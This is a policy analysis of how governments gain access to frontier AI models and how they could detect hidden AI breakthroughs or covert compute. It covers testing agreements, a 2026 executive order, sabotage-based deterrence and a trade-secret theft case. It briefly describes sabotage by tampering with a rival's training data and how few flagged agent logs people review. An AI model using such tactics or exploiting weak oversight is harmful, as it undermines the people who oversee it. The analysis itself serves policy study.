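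Government clearances would bring their own problems. At SL5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would restrict certain insights to people cleared by a single country, and exclude foreign staff. Thiergart said that US clearances take too long for the AI industry and that an extremely high proportion of its technical staff are not US citizens. Some may be impossible to replace. A developer that applied the SL5 rule strictly could lose the researchers whose ideas it wanted to protect. Thiergart would prefer a new form of vetting open to foreigners who want to work for the US side.

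Companies also need to know who is attacking them and how. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, consulted more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and other organisations. They concluded that states pose threats that no single company can handle. They want the government to share classified intelligence with developers and to pay for protection that a company could not justify commercially. The participants ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage, which a company cannot carry out itself, as the top priority.

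Several of the researchers work for Irregular, a security firm that sells services to AI developers and governments, and they disclose that the firm could profit from their recommendations. Some also worked on the two studies behind the security levels, so the agreement among these works is not independent confirmation.

Facilities are less of an obstacle. The SL5 draft borrows from the US intelligence community's published standards for rooms that hold its most sensitive secrets, but lets a company's own security chief approve the rooms. A developer could build them without official accreditation, though it might still need expert advice from the government.

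Some contact with the authorities begins before SL5. At SL4, RAND suggests that employees go to the FBI if they suspect illegitimate access involving a senior member of the company. It also recommends monitoring people with direct access to the weights, with help from counterintelligence agencies if possible.

To keep a foreign state out, a developer may have to give its own government some access. An agency that vets staff learns who works on sensitive projects and can keep someone off them by refusing a clearance. An agency that shares warnings about hackers will probably want details of breaches in return. Neither arrangement requires the agency to run a model or hold its weights, and some developers already give their government more access than this through testing and contracts. But a company that relies on an agency for clearances and warnings may find it hard to refuse if the agency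 also asks to see the model.

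## The case that a government need not spy on its own developers

A government has less reason to spy on an AI developer in its own country, because the developer may share information voluntarily. Companies want government contracts, help against foreign spies, and goodwill from the officials who decide how to regulate them. Supporters of this view conclude that a government can learn most of what it wants to know by asking.

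The fullest version of the argument is called soft nationalisation, meaning that a government gains control over AI companies without owning them. Private US companies build the leading models, the models affect military power, and the US government has long prioritised technological superiority. Officials will therefore want more influence over the companies as the models improve. Aschenbrenner expected this to end in a single government project like the one that built the first atomic bombs. Supporters of the softer version think a takeover is unlikely because investors have put more than a trillion dollars into the industry, companies such as Google run their AI research as part of a much larger business, and officials would be reluctant to end the competition that put US companies ahead.

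The theory is that the government will add one measure at a time until it has enough control to satisfy its security concerns. The mildest measures give it information, such as early access to models or officials stationed inside a company, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants. Stronger ones include a say over who may be a customer and seats on the board. Some of these measures would need a law, so the theory includes compulsion as well as agreement. But a government needs only the mildest measures to learn what an unreleased model can do.

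Some evidence suggests that both sides want such deals. In April 2026, US agencies were seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model despite the company's bitter dispute with the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described technology companies pitching ideas to the administration to keep receiving federal contracts.

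### The testing agreements

The first formal agreements date from August 2024. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published by the US standards agency NIST, announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would give a new government institute access to their major new models before and after release. The companies signed memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the arrangement and said it was important for such testing to happen at the national level, in a statement quoted in SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. He may have preferred one federal tester to different rules in each state.

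The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI and was expected to shift its focus from safety to speeding up AI development, but the institute's staff kept testing models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted revised terms that reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. Anthropic and OpenAI could have withdrawn instead, because their agreements were non-binding.

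By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. NIST did not say how many were unreleased. Developers frequently hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets testers measure what a model can do, including tasks it would refuse to do for a customer. A thief who stole the weights and stripped out the safeguards could get the model to do much the same.

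The results reach officials outside the Commerce Department. Evaluators from across government can take part, a task force of national security experts from several agencies gives regular feedback, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* reported that staff at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI under a new name, were informally reporting to a White House office. The public sees less because administration officials told CAISI to pause publication of its reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

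### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out a procedure for models with advanced hacking abilities:

1. Officials from the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. They also set the threshold for a covered frontier model.
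2. The NSA's director applies the threshold to each model after consulting other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development is covered.
4. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
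5. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get early access to help secure critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

The 30 days in step 4 end with the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. The word "other" implies that the government is itself a trusted partner, and the first to get the model.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump publicly rejected it in May, hours before he was due to sign it, saying he did not want to get in the way of the US lead over China. In Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, his adviser David Sacks calls the cut "a game changer" because companies can now comply without delaying their releases. The shorter period also leaves officials less time to find out what a model can do.

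The order requires "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property when the government gets access, along with safeguards against insiders and rules on use and disclosure. It leaves the details to a later framework. A standard clause also prevents anyone from using the order to enforce rights against the government in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked from an agency would have to sue under a contract or another law.

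The order has a clause against mandatory licensing, but it also expressly preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. That helps explain how the Commerce Department could impose export controls on two Anthropic models the same month, which Insurance Journal (2026) described as compulsion at odds with the order.

### GPT-5.6 and the trusted partners

OpenAI and the government tried this kind of cooperation before the framework existed, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 that summer. OpenAI had previewed the model to the government for about a month before launching it on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). At the government's request, it first offered the model to only about 20 partners.

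Accounts of how OpenAI chose the group differ. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that OpenAI had shared the partners' participation with the government. Altman described a much stronger government role in a memo to employees, writing that the government was approving access "customer by customer", as Quartz (2026) reported. OpenAI had not expected restrictions this severe and said such a process should not become "the long-term default". It accepted the process because it thought this was the best way to reach a general release within weeks.

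CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI then released the model publicly on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cited a source who said the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official disputed this: "No such permission is required or granted."

A week later, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration had gone further and was deciding which companies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves through Project Glasswing and Daybreak, programmes that gave selected organisations early use of models with strong hacking abilities. One person said the government would have to explicitly approve the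 partners for future launches of this kind. That power would go to a new clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which the administration had presented as a way to find and fix software flaws.

The White House denied that it approves releases and said that companies decide their "timing and scope". CNBC's report was mainly about who gets access before a general release, so the denial doesn't fully answer it. But if "scope" includes the choice of partners, the two accounts conflict. CNBC's sources are anonymous, though Altman's memo supports them on GPT-5.6. The order provides for joint selection of partners, so government approval of each one would go beyond it.

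### The August framework and the NSA

The White House said it finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through it with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. They had still not published it by 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

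Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself. The models must also have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either condition. During the review, which would involve several agencies, officials would store a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and keep detailed logs of access. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models close to release instead of early versions.

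It is unclear from public accounts whether that environment belongs to the government or to the developer. If it belongs to the government, the arrangement resembles the one at Los Alamos and gives officials something close to possession for up to 30 days. If it belongs to the developer, officials can only use what it contains.

The NSA wants more than a month of testing. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at a conference that month, as quoted in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He did not name the companies in talks with the agency or say whether any had given it an unreleased model, so his statement is evidence only of what the agency wants. "Access" could mean using a company's own service, running a version inside a government system, or receiving a model for security tests on classified networks.

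The agency was already using versions of Mythos experimentally, according to officials who spoke to the New York Times. Its staff used them to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Parts of the NSA then lost access to Mythos 5 for a time during the dispute over export controls, because of a decision by another part of the US government.

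| Arrangement | What officials get | Degree of access |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Models to test before and after release, often with weaker safeguards | Use during the tests, knowledge afterwards |
| Company previews, as with GPT-5.6 | Briefings on a model and its abilities | Knowledge |
| NSA benchmark | Classified results on hacking ability | Knowledge |
| Review under the August framework | Up to 30 days with a covered model | Use, and perhaps temporary possession |
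| NSA work with Mythos | Versions of the model for experiments | Use |
| Trusted-partner list | A say over which organisations get early access | No extra access for the government itself |

None of these arrangements is known to give the government a lasting copy of a model or the methods behind it. The case for access by agreement is therefore strongest when the government wants to learn about models and use them. That may be enough to avoid surprises and put good models to work, but the government would need much more to build such models itself.

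### How voluntary the arrangements are

A developer that refuses to hand over a model cannot stop the NSA from classifying it. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, made this point in Breaking Defense's report. He also objected that a company can neither see nor contest the benchmark behind the classification.

The label creates no duty under the order, and a company can keep developing and selling a covered model. The NSA can run its benchmark on a model that is already on sale, but to test an unreleased one it needs the developer's cooperation or some other way to get access. The label is therefore hardest to avoid for models that the government could examine anyway.

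The pressure to take part may come from elsewhere. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that when most of an industry joins a voluntary scheme, the scheme tends to become the standard for judging companies. Those that stay out may face informal pressure or damage to their reputation. The firm also advised developers to examine the terms on intellectual property before joining. Smaller companies had a harder decision, because officials had not shown the terms to all of them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported critics' concern that the government could be quietly choosing who gets a head start.

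Defenders of the arrangements argue that the alternative is worse. In Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross argues that formal regulation would stifle development and be obsolete within 48 hours of adoption. He wants a flexible structure that lets companies and the government exchange information and react quickly to problems. Sacks defends the 30-day limit on similar grounds, since a short, optional review places little burden on a company. A White House official, discussing the unpublished framework, told Axios that the government need not broadcast everything that is unclassified.

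Flexibility is a good reason to avoid detailed technical rules, but it doesn't explain why officials keep the basic terms from companies that might want to join. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside check, and that nobody has published criteria for trusted partners. It proposes a compromise. Government-funded research centres with secure facilities could assess the evaluation standards while agencies kept the final decision, and NIST could publish criteria for partners without revealing the classified benchmark.

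The GPT-5.6 case gives some support to both sides. OpenAI had started working with the administration before export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Fear of the same treatment can't explain why OpenAI began to cooperate. But it accepted terms it disliked after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, and it had good reason to think that refusing would hurt it. Officials learned about the model whether OpenAI cooperated willingly or under pressure. If they make cooperation too burdensome, however, companies may share less or share it later.

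Foreign governments have less to offer developers and less to threaten them with. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. US restrictions on early access might also explain this, since it was unclear in August whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Whatever the reason, access that depends on a company's consent had proved less reliable for a close ally than for the US government.

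### What the programmes miss

The August framework leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This hardly affects the government's access after release, because it can download the weights too, without anyone's agreement. CAISI has published an evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of such models. But the government loses advance warning, and a test that finds a dangerous ability after release comes too late to prevent its spread. The omission is also becoming more important. In July, Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released a model that largely caught up with the best US models of the time, according to CNBC.

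The order's benchmark measures only hacking, so a model could be unusually good at biology or AI research and stay below the threshold. The framework's reported mention of national security risks may be broader, but outsiders can't tell without a published definition. CAISI's agreements cover national security more generally and may fill part of this gap, but they did not cover every large developer. Meta was not among the five companies in May, though it attended the August meeting.

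A government learns little about a company's algorithmic insights by testing or buying its models. CAISI's agreements provide for joint research and information-sharing, so its staff may learn some methods, but neither announcement included a general duty to disclose them. If a company found a way to train models at a tenth of the cost, officials might not notice until it submitted a much stronger model for testing.

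The largest gap is in access to models that a company uses only in-house. Under the order, the period of government access ends with a planned release to trusted partners, so a model with no planned release has no such date. The preference for nearly finished models also makes early versions less likely to reach the government. CAISI has tested some unreleased models, but NIST has announced no rule requiring developers to submit every powerful model they run internally, or to do so when they first use it. Under the 30-day review alone, the government would not have been due to see Anthropic's Model 2, for example, because the company had no plans to release it.

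## The case that a developer could hide a breakthrough from governments

Some researchers expect the most important progress in AI to happen on models that companies never release, and to happen faster than officials can follow. A government would then learn little from an agreement to test models before release, because the company would have made its breakthrough long before it had a model to submit. The argument is strongest for the home government, which does not spy on its own companies and relies mainly on what they tell it. But a foreign government could also miss an advance that left few outward signs.

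### Why the best models may stay in-house

Every leading model stays inside its company for a while before release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee said that in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT. *Under the Radar*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, estimates that in early 2026 the best in-house models were about two months ahead of the best public ones.

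Much of this delay is routine, since engineers have to train a new model to refuse harmful requests and make it cheaper to run. Stix and colleagues worry that companies will have reasons to prolong it. A developer may earn more by keeping a model that can do the work of AI researchers for its own use than by selling it, and selling it would give rivals the same help. A company might also fear that an announcement would make its rivals work faster, attract thieves, or lead its government to slow the work down or take it over.

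A delay of two months matters more if research speeds up. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved. In its example, 10,000 copies of an AI researcher each work 100 times as fast as a person. If this made research only ten times faster overall, two months would bring as much progress as 20 months at the old pace.

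No developer is known to have reached that speed. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites a METR report that Anthropic's models were improving at certain well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably with help from its internal AI systems. At that rate, a two-month lead equals about four months of progress at the old pace. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time. They led 26% of its research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that an agent completed most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised. People still set the overall direction and approved the most consequential decisions.

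Leading companies expect to automate the rest in 2027 or 2028, according to Pistillo and colleagues. It is unclear how much this would speed up progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Estimates of how much a shortage of computing power would slow automated research differ widely, as Scher notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026).

Automation could also make a secret easier to keep. A project that now needs hundreds of researchers might need only a few dozen people directing thousands of agents. A company can record everything an agent does and erase its memory afterwards, which it can't do with an employee. It could also use AI to watch staff computers for leaks. AI could pass each team only the information it needs, which might remove much of the inconvenience that makes companies reluctant to compartmentalise their research.

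Even the company's managers might be slow to notice an advance. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of them. The reviewers are looking for misbehaviour rather than breakthroughs, but the figures give an idea of how little of the work anyone reads.

### What officials learn about internal models

In August 2025 *The Hidden AI Frontier*, an essay in AI Frontiers, said that policymakers were "flying blind" about the abilities emerging inside companies. That description is now too strong for the US government, since CAISI has tested unreleased models and Anthropic has disclosed the existence of Model 2. But developers still largely decide what to disclose and when. Pistillo and colleagues found that companies report on automated research only sporadically, and that each uses its own measures. The public version of the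 most extensive independent assessment so far omitted most of the decisive evidence, and partway through, the assessors dropped a planned check of how much computing power the company devoted to safety.

The June 2026 executive order covers in-house models weakly, a gap the America First Policy Institute calls the "undisclosed-models loophole". That month's export controls had a similar gap. They named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and a successor to Mythos reportedly finished training in late June without being covered. The institute also says the government has no visibility into Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, because the company has never released a model.

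The institute proposes that a company give officials access to any model that matches or beats its own best, even if the company doesn't plan to release the model. This would remove the incentive to avoid review by keeping a model in-house. But the institute would rely on the order's hacking benchmark, which could miss a breakthrough in AI research.

Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a broader set of disclosures. Companies would report on the abilities of their internal models, how they use them, what safeguards they apply and who has access. Several items could expose a hidden breakthrough:

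- The share of the company's computing power for running models that goes to internal ones. A sudden rise would suggest that the company had found something more valuable than serving customers.
- How long agents work without human steering, from seconds to days.
- Scores on public tests of AI research and software engineering.
- The proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews.

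Some of this information is sensitive. Rivals who learned that a company had moved most of its chips to in-house research might do the same, and details of a model family could reveal a new training run long before release. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest giving regulators the details in private and publishing only summaries. California already requires companies to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but its law does not specify details like these.

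The timing of reports is harder to fix. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting test scores after each major update to an internal model, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. If research ran at ten times its present speed, 90 days would bring about two and a half years of progress, so officials would depend on the company to recognise a major update and report it at once.

### Why a secret might not last

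People talk, and thousands of employees may have used a new model before the government hears of it. Some will move to rival companies, and others may be alarmed enough to contact an official or a journalist, with whatever protection whistleblower law gives them. A developer could keep the secret longer by limiting it to a few dozen people, but each of them would know more.

A warning also has to convince someone. AI companies and their employees make so many dramatic predictions that outsiders might dismiss a claim that research had suddenly accelerated. A whistleblower would probably need test results, internal messages or records of the model's work. An official would be easier to persuade than the public if the official could demand a demonstration and the company agreed to give one.

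Investors will ask questions too. Developers need enormous sums for chips and data centres, and investors usually want to see growing sales before they provide the money. A company that withheld its best model would have to either tell some investors about it, which would let more people in on the secret, or raise money based on its weaker products. The second option seems feasible for a company with a large business. Safe Superintelligence has even attracted investors without selling anything, by promising that its only product will be a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

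Large projects also need large buildings, but a company that already has data centres may not need new ones for a breakthrough. It can switch chips from serving customers to running its own agents, and the buildings would look the same from outside. Customers might notice slower service or tighter usage limits, but ordinary growth in demand causes those too.

All of these pressures are more likely to expose a long secret than a short one. A company might need to hide a breakthrough for only a few months, and an employee's warning could take that long to reach the right official and be believed. A foreign government with a source inside the company could learn sooner. Delaney reviews the debate about sabotage in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) and thinks US developers probably lack the security to stop China from tracking their technical progress.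 If he is right, China could know about a breakthrough that a company had hidden from the US government.

### What outsiders can see

Researchers who study how to enforce international AI agreements have examined what a state could learn about a project without the owner's help. Much of their work concerns finding chips. The supply chain is narrow, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors and three firms make the fast memory they need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to show how much researchers can trace. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, mostly without finding the individual chips. It identified the buildings that house about 15%. Its search covered only large sites and used only public sources, so an intelligence agency could presumably do better.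 Even so, hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, and a hidden project with 100,000 chips would need only about half a per cent of the world's stock.

A data centre's electricity use gives a rough idea of its size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about as many as the largest AI clusters had in 2024, draw 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip including the equipment around it. But some factories use as much electricity as a large data centre, and a state could generate its own. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

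Satellite images show construction and cooling equipment, the main feature that distinguishes data centres from other large buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten judge this method reliable for data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but less reliable for smaller ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that suppliers' records could reveal hidden sites, because data centres need many specialised parts besides chips.

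A state could try to hide a site from the satellites by building it underground or under water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater site could support training on the scale of 100,000 H100s, but only under demanding conditions. The site would be hard to find once built, though maintenance ships might reveal it. An ordinary-looking industrial building would be simpler, since nobody would find its deliveries or staff unusual.

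Hiring reveals which skills a project needs and sometimes who has joined it. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier AI research, so an intelligence agency could follow many of them. But if AI agents do more of the work, a project could grow while employing fewer people, and job advertisements and departures would reveal less about it.

A halt in publication can reveal secret research. In 1940, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov helped discover that uranium nuclei can split spontaneously. In early 1942, he visited a university library in Voronezh to look for foreign scientists' responses to the discovery. He found none, and noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He inferred that the United States was secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. American physicists had been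 holding back sensitive papers since 1940. The Soviet government restarted its uranium research later in 1942, though reports from its spies also influenced that decision.

Flyorov could infer something from the silence because scientists had been publishing actively before it, and he knew which of them should still have been publishing. The leading AI companies, by contrast, have already stopped publishing many of their methods, so one more missing paper means little. It would be a clearer sign if a group of researchers who had published steadily on one subject all stopped at about the same time. Even then, an analyst could infer that a project existed, as Flyorov did, but not how far it had got.

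None of these signs shows what a model can do. Two companies with the same number of chips may have very different models if one has better methods. A data center running research agents uses electricity much like one running models that answer customers. To judge a model's ability, a government needs to test it, see reliable test results or hear from someone who has used it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

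This uncertainty matters most to a 2025 proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues. They argue that no great power would let a rival become the only state with superintelligence, because that rival could dominate everyone else or lose control of the system. States would therefore threaten to sabotage any project that came too close. The researchers call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the major powers' position.

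A state would begin by spying on the project. It might then covertly sabotage the work, for instance by recruiting an employee to tamper with training data so that the model was worse than expected. If this failed, it could launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply, or even bomb the data centre. Finally, it would threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think that burying a data centre would be a poor defence, because construction could take three to five times as long and a rival could sabotage it in the meantime.

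The proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues assumes that states can watch each other's AI projects. A state that overlooks a dangerous project cannot threaten it, and a state that mistakes an ordinary data centre for one may start a needless conflict. They expect states to rely on espionage at first and then use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI systems could eventually inspect a rival's code on site and report only whether the project broke the rules, although they describe this as speculative.

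Better security would therefore make the scheme harder to run. Delaney suggests that people who favour mutual sabotage might want to avoid SL5, so that rivals could see more of each other's projects. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep model weights from terrorists and other rogue actors. Developers would need enough security to stop these actors without shutting out a rival state's intelligence services.

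### Can rivals watch each other well enough?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments would detect a breakthrough. The first of his four objections is that states counting chips and data centres would miss advances in algorithms, architecture and the use of data, any of which could put a project ahead.

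Arnold's example is R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek had developed it with far less money and equipment than comparable US models needed. Arnold quotes The Cipher Brief, which reported that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. The Cipher Brief took their surprise as a sign that US intelligence agencies had not warned them of DeepSeek's achievement.

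But DeepSeek had shown a preview of a reasoning model in November 2024 and published a detailed technical report in December on V3, the model underlying R1. The surprise is therefore better evidence that officials weren't paying close attention than that a company can keep a secret. It does support Arnold's point about measurement, since anyone who judged DeepSeek by its hardware would have underestimated it, and a company that published nothing would have been even harder to assess.

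Arnold also thinks progress could come too fast for intelligence agencies. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that in most projections an intelligence recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks it might take only days or weeks. Nobody has observed a recursion, so both sides rely on forecasts.

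A related problem is deciding when a recursion has begun. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a state can see a nuclear missile coming, while AI research advances by degrees. A defender of the proposal replied under their essay that a recursion would take months and be noticeable. Its start might still be hard to identify. Anthropic's own figures show the share of research and development led by AI rising from less than 1% to 26% in six months, and there was no obvious point at which a rival would have known to act. If the company did not publish such a figure, a rival would need someone inside it, or access to its records, to learn it.

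Arnold's third objection is that an agency would have too many organisations to watch. At least a dozen US companies develop frontier models, some at several sites. He expects the United States to have more trouble infiltrating Chinese companies than China has with American ones, although many Chinese developers publish their model weights. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier development still needs billions of dollars of hardware in large, hot data centres, and that most companies' security is lax. Both points are reasonable for now, but neither would count for much if a company improved its security and worked in data centres that were already known.

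The last objection is that a rival may treat spying as an attack, since an agent who can measure its progress can probably steal its methods too. The rival may also spread false information to make its project look less advanced. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden advances could lead to conflict, but say that any race to superintelligence carries these risks. This answers the charge that their proposal creates the danger, but it does not show that states could monitor one another's projects well enough for the threats to work.

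Accurate information may not be enough either. Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. Their government could follow a US project closely and still misjudge what it meant. He sees about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. He gives a 60% chance that China would then delay US development by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. The proposal needs all three to happen, which gives it about a 25% chance of going as planned. These figures are one analyst's judgement.

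### How large a project can stay hidden

Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviews 28 measures states could use to enforce a ban on certain kinds of AI research. He thinks whistleblowers and traditional intelligence work would be the best at finding covert projects. He suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests guaranteeing asylum to informants and their families. Surprise inspections and interviews with researchers could follow up a tip, though no state has yet used its right to demand such an inspection under the treaty banning chemical weapons.

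Some AI research is hard to detect because it needs so little equipment. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers could have worked out about half of those innovations with fewer than eight H100 chips. Eight H100s draw about 10 kilowatts, a thousandth of the power at which satellites can reliably detect a cluster, and Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size in the world. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would need more chips as it came closer to a frontier model, which would make it easier to find.

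Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and expects it to get harder once AI can do the research. Until then, a covert project needs both experts and chips, and an agency can look for either, but afterwards the project may need only chips.

| Project | Approximate power | Where it could hide | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 10 kilowatts | An ordinary office | An informant, intercepted messages or a published result |
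| Just under 10,000 H100s | Up to 10 megawatts | A warehouse or small factory | Chip sales, suppliers' records or staff |
| 100,000 H100s | 130 megawatts | A disguised industrial site or a mine | Construction, power supply, missing chips or staff |
| A developer's own data centre | No change needed | Among its normal work | Records of chip use, tests of internal models or staff |

No published evidence gives a reliable time limit for any of these projects. Governments could gather some by disguising clusters of different sizes and asking analysts who did not know the locations to find them. The share they found, and how long it took, would show which sizes can stay hidden from satellites and other outside methods. A complete register of chips would also help. If states could account for all but 20,000 of the world's advanced chips, nobody could be running a secret project with 100,000. Hundreds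 of thousands or more still have no known owner, so states can't yet rule out a secret project of that size.

The most useful evidence about a known developer would be the dates when each internal model first matched the company's previous best, when the government learned of it, and when outsiders did. The six months for GPT-4 and the estimated two months for models in early 2026 measure only how long companies kept models from the public. If the dates showed that officials usually learned of a new model within days, a company would have little time to hide a breakthrough, but if officials usually learned of it at the pre-release review, the company could hide it for as long as it was willing to delay release.

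## What known thefts, leaks and intrusions show

Outsiders and insiders have stolen AI developers' methods, read their internal discussions and run a restricted model without permission. No public case shows a state copying a frontier model's weights. The known cases are the best available evidence on whether developers can keep out a determined state, although only a few clearly involve a state.

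### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. The trade secrets in the case were closer to algorithmic insights, because they would help someone else train large models. They did not include model weights.

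Ding's motive seems to have been commercial. A Chinese start-up offered him $14,800 a month to become its chief technology officer, according to Dark Reading's *Google Engineer Steals AI Trade Secrets for Chinese Companies*. By early 2023 he was founding his own company in China, and he told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

Google's investigators noticed another upload in December 2023, but Ding explained it away. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later, according to the indictment as reported by Fortune (2024), Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as chief executive of a Chinese company. Google then checked its surveillance records, about 19 months after the first upload, and found that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China.

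In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official said he had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts. He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. He sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reported. Ding is appealing. In October the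 United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

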